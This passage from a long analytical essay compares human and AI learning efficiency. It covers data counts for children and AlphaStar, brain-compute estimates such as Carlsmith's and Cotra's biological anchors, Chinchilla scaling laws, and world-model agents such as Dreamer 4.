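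A corpus of 40 trillion tokens holds about 1.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits if each token carries four bits of information. The child then receives 15 times as much data, and the essay's author guesses that the other senses might double that. The uncertainty is large. A commenter on the essay gets 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> bits for a somewhat longer period by assuming the senses take in a billion bits per second, and calls this an upper bound.

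Much of this stream is repetitive. A child who looks at the same kitchen for an hour receives about 40 billion bits at the corrected rate, but learns little after the first minute. The estimate accounts for the eye's compression, but not for repetition over hours and years. Ilya Sutskever raised this point in his interview with Patel. He recalled that at five he could probably recognise cars well enough to drive, even though five-year-olds spend most of their time at home and see little variety.

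People who have never been able to see are better evidence of how much the quantity of sensory data matters than any count of bits. Byrnes points out that people blind from birth, and deafblind people, are basically as clever and capable as anyone else, except where a task directly needs the missing sense. He believes vision supplies more than 99 per cent of the sensory data that reaches the brain, and vision and hearing together more than 99.5 per cent. If so, a child can lose nearly all of that data and still learn about the world and master a language, so the quantity of sensory data can't be what makes people efficient learners.

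How much this proves depends on vision's share of sensory data. If it is 99 per cent, as Byrnes estimated, a blind child receives about 2.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits by the age of 12, roughly a seventh of the text corpus. But if the other senses together match vision, as the essay's author guesses, the blind child still gets 15 times as much as the model. Byrnes said that he hadn't double-checked his figures and that the method of calculation is controversial, and he cited no studies of blind or deafblind people's abilities. Helen Keller, the best-known deafblind writer, could see and hear until she was 19 months old, so her case isn't clear evidence either.

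Even so, the blind child's success makes it unlikely that video alone would close the gap. Blind and sighted children both act on the world and observe the result. Another commenter on the essay suggests that this is what matters, because people can look for the information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes, while a model in pre-training is given text it didn't choose. Byrnes adds that a fair count should include the images and video that current models train on, so comparing a sighted child's data with a model's text alone is also unfair.

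### Drivers and StarCraft players

Comparing a learner driver with a self-driving car has the same problem on a larger scale. A teenager who practises for 30 hours at an average of 30 miles an hour covers 900 miles. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, and Tesla's customers have covered 10 billion while supervising its driving software. The ratios, about 220,000 and 11 million, are nearly meaningless as measures of learning, because many of those miles were ordinary trips that would have happened even if the software had nothing left to learn. The standard is also different, because a new driver with 30 hours' practice is far from safe.

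The teenager's years of seeing and moving about account for some of the rest, and the size of the car's computer may also contribute. Tesla's Hardware 4, which many of its cars carry, has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The human brain has around 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, which is very uncertain, a network that fills the car's memory is nearly 5,000 times smaller than the brain. Larger networks generally need less data to reach a given level of error, so a small one in a car needs data from more miles of driving. A company could train a much larger network in a data centre, but that network wouldn't fit in the car's memory.

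Byrnes replied that no known general algorithm could learn to drive the way the teenager does. This avoids the unfair comparison, but it relies on the fact that nobody has done it, and a company that wants a working taxi has little reason to spend years trying when a purpose-built system already drives. The essay's author conceded, though, that a few algorithmic ideas are missing, especially for learning a world model that carries over to new situations. Both sides therefore agree that the teenager can do something present systems can't, but they disagree about how hard it would be to add.

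Researchers can count the practice more exactly in games. AlphaStar is a program from DeepMind that reached Grandmaster level, the top rank, at the strategy game StarCraft II. It first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. At about ten minutes each, these come to 18.5 years of continuous play. It then improved by playing against versions of itself. For this second stage some accounts give 60,000 years and others 13,300. The paper on AlphaStar doesn't give a total, according to *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, but its technical details are enough to calculate one. Twelve training set-ups ran for 44 days. Each took in about 50,000 steps of play a second and used every step twice, so about 25,000 were new, and a step covered 0.369 seconds of the game:

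12 × 25,000 × 0.369 × 44 × 86,400 ≈ 4.2 × 10<sup>11</sup> seconds ≈ 13,300 years

Even if every step had been new, the total would be under 27,000 years, so the figure of 60,000 is hard to reconcile with the published settings. The 13,300 years also cover all twelve set-ups, or about 1,100 years each if divided evenly.

Suppose a professional has played ten hours a day for five years, or about two years without a break. AlphaStar's imitation stage alone then took about nine times as much play as the professional needed, and its self-play took more than 6,000 times as much, or about 500 times as much for a single set-up. Unlike the miles on the road, these ratios count practice that the system learned from. But the professional knew before the first game what a soldier, a wall and a shortage of money are, while AlphaStar had to learn how such things behave from the game.

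### What prior knowledge is worth

Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured how much such knowledge helps. They gave people a simple platform game, in which a figure climbs ladders and avoids dangers, and then changed its appearance but not its rules, so that players could no longer rely on their experience of the world. In one version, plain blocks replaced the recognisable objects. Others added distracting blocks or covered the background in textures that hid which surfaces a player could stand on. The researchers also made things that behaved alike look different, and turned the game on its side so that gravity seemed to pull the wrong way.

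Most of these changes slowed people down considerably. When the main visual clues to objects were all hidden together, the time to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising sequences of moves. Dubey and colleagues also tested a reinforcement learning program with a reward for curiosity on a smaller related game. Hiding what objects were and what they were for left the program largely unaffected, because it had never used that information. This suggests that the changes slowed people mainly by stopping them from using what they already knew, and not simply by making the game harder for any learner.

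Prior knowledge was therefore worth at least a factor of ten in this game. The true figure is probably higher, because even in the hardest version players could still see shapes, find their way around and expect objects to go on existing. The experiment couldn't remove that knowledge, since no adult lacks it. A commenter on the essay mentions a program into which researchers built general assumptions about objects, physics, agents and goals. It learned Atari-style games from nearly as little play as people need. As another commenter replied, the program didn't use deep learning. Its success therefore shows that such assumptions are useful, but not that a neural network could easily acquire them.

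### Evolution as a source of priors

Childhood experience can't fully explain how fast people learn, since children also learn fast from an early age. Frank's first explanation, like Chollet's, is that evolution has shaped the brain in advance. Infants may be born with some basic knowledge, or with a brain structure that lets them acquire it quickly.

The genome limits how much knowledge people could inherit. It has about 3 billion base pairs, or around 700 megabytes of raw content, which must cover the whole body. According to *AI Learning Efficiency*, a version of Llama 3.1 with only 8 billion parameters needs about 12 gigabytes, or 17 times as much. A child's genes also don't depend on the language its parents speak. The genome therefore can't contain anything like a pre-trained language model, but it could contain a method of learning, a plan for the brain's wiring and basic rewards such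 as curiosity, hunger and pain.

A short addition of this kind can make a large difference. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, points are so rare that programs learn almost nothing by ordinary trial and error. Programs that are also rewarded for reaching new situations do much better, and one of them, Agent57, beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a well-known Atari set. That result measures how well Agent57 played, regardless of how much practice it needed. Developers would also have to find the less obvious drives themselves, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find them. Byrnes doubts that rewards explain much of the gap and attributes most of it to a way of learning that nobody has discovered yet.

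Sutskever thinks evolution explains only some abilities well. Our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so people may have inherited a very strong prior for both. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and these didn't exist until recently. He concludes that people "might have just better machine learning, period", meaning a better general way of learning rather than inherited knowledge.

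The argument is weaker for language, which Sutskever first included. Language is old enough that evolution could have prepared us for it, and many linguists believe that children are born with constraints specific to grammar. Bazin and colleagues find that the BabyLM results neither establish nor refute this. Mathematics and programming are better examples, though people may learn them by reusing older abilities, such as planning and a sense of space and quantity. Both subjects also take years of schooling, and many people never become good at them. Still, it is hard to see how inherited knowledge about objects and animals could explain most of a student's ability to learn to write a compiler.

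The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If people learn efficiently mainly because of what they already know, pre-training can give an AI much the same knowledge, and the large amount of data and compute this takes is needed only once. If people instead have a better method of learning, pre-training doesn't supply it, and the AI would be at a disadvantage whenever it encountered something new.

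### How much of the gap remains

After these corrections, no single ratio describes the gap between people and models. For basic grammar the gap is small, since models come close to people after training on 100 million words, though they go through those words repeatedly. For broad knowledge, models use at least 100,000 times as much text, but they also end up with far more knowledge than any 12-year-old. Sutskever told Patel that even a 15-year-old has much less knowledge than a model but understands what they know more deeply, and wouldn't make the mistakes that models make. It is unknown how much of the extra text goes toward broader knowledge and how much makes up for slower learning.

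A more useful comparison is how much language children and models need before they can learn a new task from a few examples. Children can do this by the age of five, after 8 million to 84 million tokens of language, while the mechanism behind this ability appeared in models after 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens, between 30 and 600 times as many. The true ratio could be higher, because a model that has the mechanism isn't necessarily as good at using it as a child. It could also be lower, because the models' developers weren't trying to train them on less text, and the comparison leaves out everything the child saw and touched.

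*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* is largely right that unfair comparisons explain the most extreme ratios. It also claims that known techniques, including practice in a learned simulation, could close most of the remaining gap, but this is still a forecast. After three editions of BabyLM, no model trained on as many words as a child encounters has matched what a child can do with language. Evidence from blind and deafblind people makes it doubtful that the models' lack of images is the main reason. A fair working estimate is that models still need tens to hundreds of times more language data than people do, though the true figure could be much lower or higher.

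## How much computation does it take to learn what an adult knows?

The usual estimate treats growing up as a training run. If the brain does the equivalent of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a person needs about 30 years, or 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, to become a fully competent adult, then the total is

10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds = 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

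A brain learns while it works, so this figure includes the computation for both. The number of seconds is fairly certain. If a bright 15-year-old already knows enough, the answer is only halved. Nearly all the uncertainty is about the brain's speed, which nobody can look up the way they could a chip's.

### How fast is a brain?

The figure of 10<sup>15</sup> comes from Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy that draws on conversations with more than 30 experts. The method he trusts most counts signals between nerve cells. The brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, and each passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, for a total of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, matching the brain takes 10<sup>13</sup>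 to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second.

Carlsmith checks this against other methods. One takes the computation that artificial systems need to roughly match one part of the brain, such as the visual cortex, and scales it up to the whole brain. Another calculates an upper limit from the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy that physics allows for erasing a bit of information. He concludes that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is a less than 10 per cent chance that the task needs more than 10<sup>21</sup>.

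Over 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, his main range gives 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for a lifetime's learning. The familiar figure of 10<sup>24</sup> is in the middle of this range, which spans a factor of 10,000.

Carlsmith estimated how much computation would be enough with the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. He warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. He also left memory out of his estimates, though it can be a tighter limit than computation. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the connection strengths in one brain simulation, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every step.

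### Cotra's biological anchors

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his work in a 2020 draft report on when AI might become transformative, meaning that it changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report became known as "biological anchors" because it uses quantities from biology to estimate the compute needed to train such a system.

The lifetime anchor is the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of one upbringing. The evolution anchor counts the computation in animals' nervous systems over evolutionary history, on the assumption that training would also have to repeat the search that produced the brain's design. The neural-network anchors start with a network that does about as much computation per second as a brain and use scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size and data, to estimate how much training it would need. Another anchor takes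 the number of parameters from the size of the genome. All of these other anchors give much higher totals than the lifetime anchor.

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5 per cent. She also expected artificial learners to be less efficient than brains, so she multiplied the lifetime figure by an uncertain factor centred on 1,000, which raised its middle value to about 10<sup>27</sup>. Byrnes (2021) quotes her reasons at length in a critique, *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*.

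One reason was that nobody had built transformative AI, though if the lifetime anchor was right, there was a good chance that a rich company could already have done so for between $30 million and $1 billion. By her estimate, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP cost about $10 million in 2019, and DeepMind had already used about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on AlphaStar, its StarCraft program.

The anchor also fit poorly with what Cotra knew about neural networks. For the total to be so low, a network would have to use only 10<sup>11</sup> or 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP for each second of experience, at least a thousand times less than the brain, and learn from exercises lasting 1 to 10 seconds. She doubted that engineers would beat natural selection by so much. She also thought that many important abilities require waiting much longer than 10 seconds to find out whether a decision was right.

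In reply, Byrnes assumes for the sake of argument that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm, that this algorithm is fundamentally different from deep neural networks, and that people will eventually work it out. If so, there is no reason to expect neural-network scaling laws to apply to it. The companies' failure to train such a system also proves little, because they couldn't run an algorithm that nobody had discovered. On these assumptions, Byrnes finds it plausible, by which he means more than 25 per cent likely, that training would cost less than $10 million.

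Byrnes also accuses Cotra of counting the same inefficiency twice. At 5 billion FLOP per joule, a computer doing 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second draws 200 kilowatts, while a brain draws about 20 watts. Since the computer already uses 10,000 times as much power, he considers it absurd to multiply by another 1,000 because human inventions are generally less efficient than natural ones. He is right about hardware, but Cotra's factor also allows for artificial learners that get less out of each operation, and converting synapses into FLOP doesn't account for that. Byrnes avoids this problem only by assuming that the new algorithm learns as well as the brain's.

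### The case for one gaming card

Byrnes went further in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He gave a 75 per cent chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run an AI at human speed and with John von Neumann's ability in science, once developers had spent about three years making the algorithm efficient.

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count but thinks the evidence favours the lower figures, 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> signals a second at 1 FLOP each. The card performs 8.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per second, roughly the top of that range. He considers even this estimate far too high, because it measures the computation needed to imitate neurons, and a programmer who understood what the neurons achieve could get the same result more directly. For example, one line of code that computes a sine wave might do the same job as a circuit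 of 30 neurons that sends a wave of activity around a loop.

Old video games show how much computation a less exact copy can save. The Super Nintendo ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to reproduce it perfectly struggled to make his software keep up on a 3-gigahertz PC, which is a thousand times faster, but less exact programs had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes suggests the saving for brains is perhaps a factor of 100, though he says he is stating this "without justification".

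The card must also hold what an adult knows. Byrnes guesses that at least a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge a language model has, such as vocabulary and facts about insects, and that this knowledge would compress to about 10<sup>10</sup> bits. The whole cortex would then store about 10<sup>11</sup> bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes. A person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would reach about the same total. This is only a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes's explanation is partly that synapses also do calculations, so one piece of knowledge may need many of them. The card can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second.

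In 2024 Byrnes added two corrections. A reader had reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word, so he raised his limit from 10 to 100 gigabytes. That is more than the 16 gigabytes of memory he had assumed for the card, and the card could read all 100 gigabytes only 10 times a second. This may not matter much if most memories are dormant at any moment. He argues that they are, because a friend's hint can bring back something forgotten. He kept his headline probabilities.

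Byrnes had also confused the amount of useful information in a brain with the capacity the brain needs to learn it. He now thinks a learner may have to keep track of a huge number of possible ideas about the world, nearly all of them false, in case evidence for one builds up. This would explain why developers get better results by training a large model and then compressing it than by training a small one. It also means that a card with enough memory to run a finished AI may not have enough to train one.

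The claim about training also requires more speed. A card that only just keeps up with a brain would need 20 years to give an AI 20 years of experience. *Foom & Doom 1* puts the compute for training from scratch at a thousandth of what developers were using for language models in 2022, or about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP if GPT-4 is the example. The card would take more than seven years to do that much computation at its rated speed, but Byrnes suggests "many months". To fit 20 years of experience into one year, the card would have to run the learner at 20 times human speed, so the learner could use no more than about 4 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per second, a twenty-fifth of the 10<sup>14</sup> ceiling.

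So training on one card depends heavily on the saving that Byrnes doesn't justify, but running an AI on it doesn't. The card is several times faster with less precise numbers, which would help. Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten H100s, a type of data-centre chip, and to finish in a couple of weeks. Each H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, so ten would take just over three weeks to do 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which is still extremely cheap for a training run.

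### Why it might take a thousand times more

The essay that attributed most of the data gap to unfair comparisons also rejects Byrnes's estimate. Its author thinks that training an AGI will probably take at least a thousand times the compute that the best consumer card can provide. The programs that learn most efficiently from experience have done so in narrow settings such as Atari games, while an AGI would also have to learn language, physics, social life and the use of tools. A thousand RTX 4090s running for a year could do about 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or 2.6 times the standard lifetime estimate. The author is much less sure that a finished AGI would be too big to run on a gaming card.

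Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and AI hardware, also arrives at about a thousand graphics cards, but he bases his figure on how fast they can move data in and out of memory. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), he estimates that a 30-year upbringing takes 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and moves about as many bytes in and out of memory. A brain can do this because its synapses both store and process information. A graphics chip keeps its memory separate, and can do hundreds of times as many operations per second as it can fetch bytes. At 10<sup>12</sup> bytes a second, one card would need about 32,000 years to move 10<sup>24</sup> bytes, so it would take about a thousand cards to move them in 30 years. Cannell predicted that AGI would need about as much training compute as GPT-4.

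Cannell and Byrnes disagree about whether those bytes have to move. According to Byrnes, Cannell objected that if human memory can be compressed so much, using the compressed version would take more computation. Byrnes answered with a comparison to GPT-3, which stores its knowledge compactly. He estimated that GPT-3 uses 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP to process and learn from one token, and that a tenth of the cortex uses ten times as much on a thought lasting 0.3 seconds, so the brain doesn't seem to save computation by storing knowledge less compactly. His figure for GPT-3 is too low, because learning from a token takes about three times as much computation as reading it, but GPT-3 still uses less than the cortex after the correction. The comparison is also weak because nobody knows whether a token and a thought involve similar amounts of intellectual work. Byrnes lowered his probabilities slightly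 after the exchange.

Ilya Sutskever raised a more basic doubt in his interview with Patel, saying that human neurons may do more computation than people think. Some evidence supports this. In 2021, Beniaguev and colleagues found that an artificial network needed five to eight layers to reproduce a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron. Byrnes replies that much of this complexity may serve no purpose. Engineers model a transistor's physics with 22 parameters, even though it only switches on and off in a computer. Neuroscientists don't yet know how much of a neuron's behaviour matters for thinking, so a figure of 10<sup>16</sup> or 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second remains possible.

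Byrnes worries most that researchers will miss some principle that saves the brain a lot of computation and will make up for it with larger machines. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* expects brain-like AI to be inefficient at first, and thinks someone will use a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

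### How large are current training runs?

Epoch AI, a non-profit that collects data on AI development, estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. The largest run Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Many developers don't publish enough to calculate such figures, so there may well be larger runs. If the trend has continued since Grok 4, the largest run would now be around 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

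The table compares Grok 4 with a 30-year upbringing under the different estimates. It includes the median of 108 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus of the computing speed a human-level AI would need five years after its first demonstration.

| Estimate | FLOP per second | FLOP over 30 years | Upbringings in Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of Carlsmith's main range | 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> | 50,000 |
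| Byrnes's ceiling | 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>23</sup> | 5,000 |
| Carlsmith's central figure | 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> | 500 |
| High end of Carlsmith's main range | 10<sup>17</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 5 |
| Metaculus median | 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.7 |
| Carlsmith's unlikely extreme | 10<sup>21</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> | 0.0005 |

Developers passed the central estimate some time ago. GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or 21 upbringings, and by mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Some of these figures are rough because Epoch inferred the compute from test scores when developers gave too few details. When Epoch tried this method on models with known compute, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is small compared with a factor of 500.

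If Carlsmith's central figure is about right, companies already had enough raw compute to run an algorithm as good as the brain's for a whole upbringing many times over, so a shortage of it can't explain why models learn less efficiently than people. The explanation must be that their algorithms learn less from each operation, that their chips can't move data fast enough, as Cannell argues, or that the models use the extra compute to learn things no person learns.

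A large model learns dozens of languages and something about nearly every subject, so the ratio of 500 doesn't mean that current algorithms are 500 times worse than the brain's. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a model that knew only what a typical adult knows. The ratio also doesn't show that an algorithm needing much less compute is within reach. The brain starts with a design that evolution had already tested, and an estimate of the brain's computation over a lifetime leaves out the computation it took to find that design.

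Similarly, Epoch's figures cover only the final training run, not the experiments that came before it. Its analysts concluded that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total. They cite projections that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Larger training runs have also strengthened Cotra's objection that nobody had built transformative AI at the scale of the lifetime anchor. AlphaStar, the largest run of 2019, used about 1/10,000 of the compute in her adjusted figure of 10<sup>27</sup>. Grok 4 used half of her figure, and it hasn't changed the world as the Industrial Revolution did. But Byrnes's answer still applies, because none of these runs used the kind of algorithm he has in mind.

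### Learning everything once, or adding one skill

All these estimates are for a learner that starts from nothing. A human-level AI would already have finished its initial training, and the argument for fast learning is about how much computation it would need to learn the next job.

Byrnes points out that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one more year of the engineer's work. For AI, he cites a far larger ratio from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who estimated that the compute used to train a human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. Byrnes has no firm explanation for the gap between the two ratios.

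Fine-tuning shows how the costs compare in a current model. A common rule of thumb for language models in which every parameter takes part in processing every token is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to predict the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, close to the 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> that Epoch lists. A child encounters about 100 million words, or 140 million tokens, by the age of 12. Training the model on that much text about a new profession would take about 3.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, roughly 1/100,000 of the original training. A single RTX 4090 could do that much arithmetic in seven weeks, although the model is far too big for its memory.

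Companies have already benefited from this difference. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, they turned to training pre-trained models further in reasoning, which for a time brought gains comparable to those from larger pre-training runs at a tiny fraction of the cost. Such gains may become more expensive, as Epoch's analysts expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs once it had worked out how to use more compute in these later stages.

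Even a very inefficient AI might have enough compute to learn a new job. A person who takes six months to become productive works about 1,000 hours in that time, during which the brain performs about 3.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP at the central estimate. An AI that needed a thousand times as much would use 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train Grok 4. A cluster that could train Grok 4 in three months would finish in about 16 hours, if the training material already existed.

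The conclusion depends on the estimate of the brain's computation and on the number of jobs. At 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second, the same AI would need 3.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to learn one job, nearly three-quarters of what Grok 4's training used. At the central estimate, a company that taught it a thousand jobs separately would use 3.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, seven times as much as Grok 4's training. More compute would also be needed if developers had to repeat a lot of old material to keep the model from losing earlier skills, or if a new job required abilities that the model could gain only through another round of pre-training.

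## Does learning from less data require more computation?

Companies can probably afford far more compute than a human brain uses while growing up, but they have few training examples for many jobs. An AI might make up for this by doing more computation on each example. It could use a larger network, practise in a simulation it has learned, or go over the same material many times.

### Trading size against data

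The best-known formula for the trade between size and data comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a scaling law to the results:

L = E + A / N<sup>a</sup> + B / D<sup>b</sup>

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. A loss of 4.3 roughly corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among more than 70 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.9 to fewer than seven. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since text is never fully predictable. The second term is the error due to the network's limited size, and the third is the error due to limited training.

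Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from a chart in the original paper and found that the published constants fit them badly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded one exponent too coarsely. The corrected law is

L = 1.817 + 482.0 / N<sup>0.3478</sup> + 2,085.4 / D<sup>0.3658</sup>

Because the terms add, enlarging the network reduces only the second one. Suppose D is 10<sup>8</sup> tokens, a little less than a 12-year-old has encountered. Under the original constants, the data term is then

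410.7 / (10<sup>8</sup>)<sup>0.28</sup> ≈ 2.4

and under the corrected ones it is about 2.5. It stays there however large N becomes.

### The brain as a very large network

*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* uses this law to explain part of people's advantage. Developers usually want the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, and the law implies that they should increase parameters and data in roughly equal proportion, with about 20 tokens per parameter. Evolution was limited by data instead, because a lifetime provides only so much experience, while a species can evolve a bigger brain if it can find the food to run it. People therefore have about 150 trillion synapses but hear only about one word for every 1.5 million of them by the age of 12. This ratio wastes computation but makes sense when data is scarce.

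The table applies the corrected law to this idea, counting each synapse as a parameter. Chinchilla is the model Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their findings.

| Network | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest in the experiments | 70 million | 100 million | 0.90 | 2.47 | 5.19 |
| Brain-sized | 150 trillion | 100 million | 0.01 | 2.47 | 4.29 |
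| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |

Making the network two million times larger lowers the loss, but still leaves it far above Chinchilla's. To match Chinchilla, the brain-sized network would need about 210 billion tokens, which is a seventh of what Chinchilla used but 1,500 times what a 12-year-old has encountered. At six operations per parameter for each token, training it would take about 320 times as much compute as training Chinchilla. Under this law, a larger network can replace some data by using far more compute, but size alone can't make a child's amount of data enough to match Chinchilla.

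The calculation goes well beyond the range of the experiments. The experiments used at least 5 billion tokens of text, 50 times the 100 million in the calculation, and a brain-sized network would be more than 9,000 times larger than the largest network trained.

In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on only 100 million to 400 million tokens, repeating the text several times. The additive law fitted the results poorly. It implies that cutting the data from 400 million tokens to 100 million should raise every model's loss by the same amount, but the loss rose more for larger models.

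The old law was also too pessimistic. On 100 million tokens, the largest model reached a loss of 3.35, while the corrected law gives 4.29 even for an infinitely large network, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different text. Xu and colleagues proposed a law in which a shortage of either resource limits the benefit of the other. It implies a loss of about 3.3 for an infinitely large network trained on 100 million tokens, so their largest model had already gained nearly all the benefit of size. The figure of 2.4 is therefore unreliable for so little text, but the conclusion that size alone isn't enough still holds.

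Byrnes rejects the picture of the brain as an enormous language model, though he accepts that it is coherent and says it is popular among people who think that scale is all AI needs. He argues that brains keep learning throughout life, plan with a model of the world and don't learn by imitation in the way language models do. He also argues that the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* he adds that different kinds of network have different scaling curves, as transformers and the older LSTM networks do. The limit in the table therefore applies to transformers trained in the usual way, and a new algorithm might not have the same limit.

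### Practice in a learned simulation

A second way to save data is for a program to learn a world model and practise inside it. EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, learns Atari games in this way. As *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* describes it, the program works roughly as follows:

1. It plays the game and stores what it saw, what it did and how many points it got.
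2. It uses these records to train a world model, which predicts what will follow from each action.
3. Before it moves, it tries a sample of possible actions in the world model and spends more simulations on the promising ones.
4. It trains itself to favour the actions that did best in this search.
5. It goes back over old records with its improved model, and gets better lessons from the same play.

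The test allows 100,000 steps of play, or about two hours. On a scale where 1 is the human baseline, EfficientZero V2 averaged 2.43 across the games, with a median of 1.29. It does somewhat better than people in a typical game, and its average is higher than its median because it does extremely well in some games. It still struggles in games where points are rare and exploration takes a long time. For example, it has to discover that a key opens a door, which a person would guess.

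Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap published in 2025, learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game. Getting a diamond takes a long sequence of steps, including making several tools. The researchers used 2,500 hours of recorded human play, with video and the players' mouse and keyboard actions. First, a large network learned to predict what the screen would show after each action. The agent then practised inside this simulation, with rewards based on notes in the recordings about what the players had achieved. It did much better than earlier systems that learned to imitate people from 100 times as much data.

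Training didn't require records of the players' actions for most of the video. When the researchers supplied mouse and keyboard records for only 100 of the 2,500 hours, the network still learned most of what it had learned with records for all 2,500. This is promising for jobs where video is plentiful but records of what people did are scarce. But 2,500 hours is more than a year of full-time play, so Dreamer 4 hasn't matched human sample efficiency.

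Both systems use more computation so that they need less real experience, simulating many hours of play for each hour of actual play. Byrnes objects that simulated practice still counts when we compare machines with people. His example is AlphaZero, which learned from about 40 million games against itself. If it had needed only 100 games with an outside program to learn the rules, and could have simulated the other 39,999,900 internally, Byrnes would find that interesting but would still consider the 40 million games an important fact about how AlphaZero learns.

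Byrnes points out that people who play chess in their heads or relive an embarrassing memory are paying little attention to their surroundings. Their imagined practice therefore replaces other experience instead of adding a large hidden amount to it. Playing 40 million games at one a minute, without sleep, would take 76 years. A commenter on the essay suggested that people may run simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time. Byrnes finds this implausible, but neither offered a measurement.

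The objection shows that EfficientZero V2 doesn't learn the way people do, but it matters less for a forecast. If an employer has two hours of examples and plenty of chips, the simulated practice requires only compute. A greater difficulty is that the value of this practice depends on how accurate the simulation is. Nobody has exact rules for how a customer will react to a late delivery, as AlphaZero had for chess.

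According to the essay, nobody has built a world model general enough to train language models across everything they do. One reason is that companies have concentrated on tasks such as programming, where running the real code takes little compute and is more accurate than predicting the result with a model. Self-driving car companies do use learned simulations, and Waymo trains its software on billions of simulated miles. They still need a great deal of real driving, though this may be partly because the computers in the cars are small.

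### More from the same text

The simplest way to get more out of a fixed amount of text is to train on it more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text for up to four passes works almost as well as training on the same total amount of new text. Four passes take four times as much compute as one pass through the same text, and further passes quickly become less useful.

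In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how well language models could learn from only 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. Repeating the text and using larger networks helped at first, but then the models began to memorise the text and predicted new text less well. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

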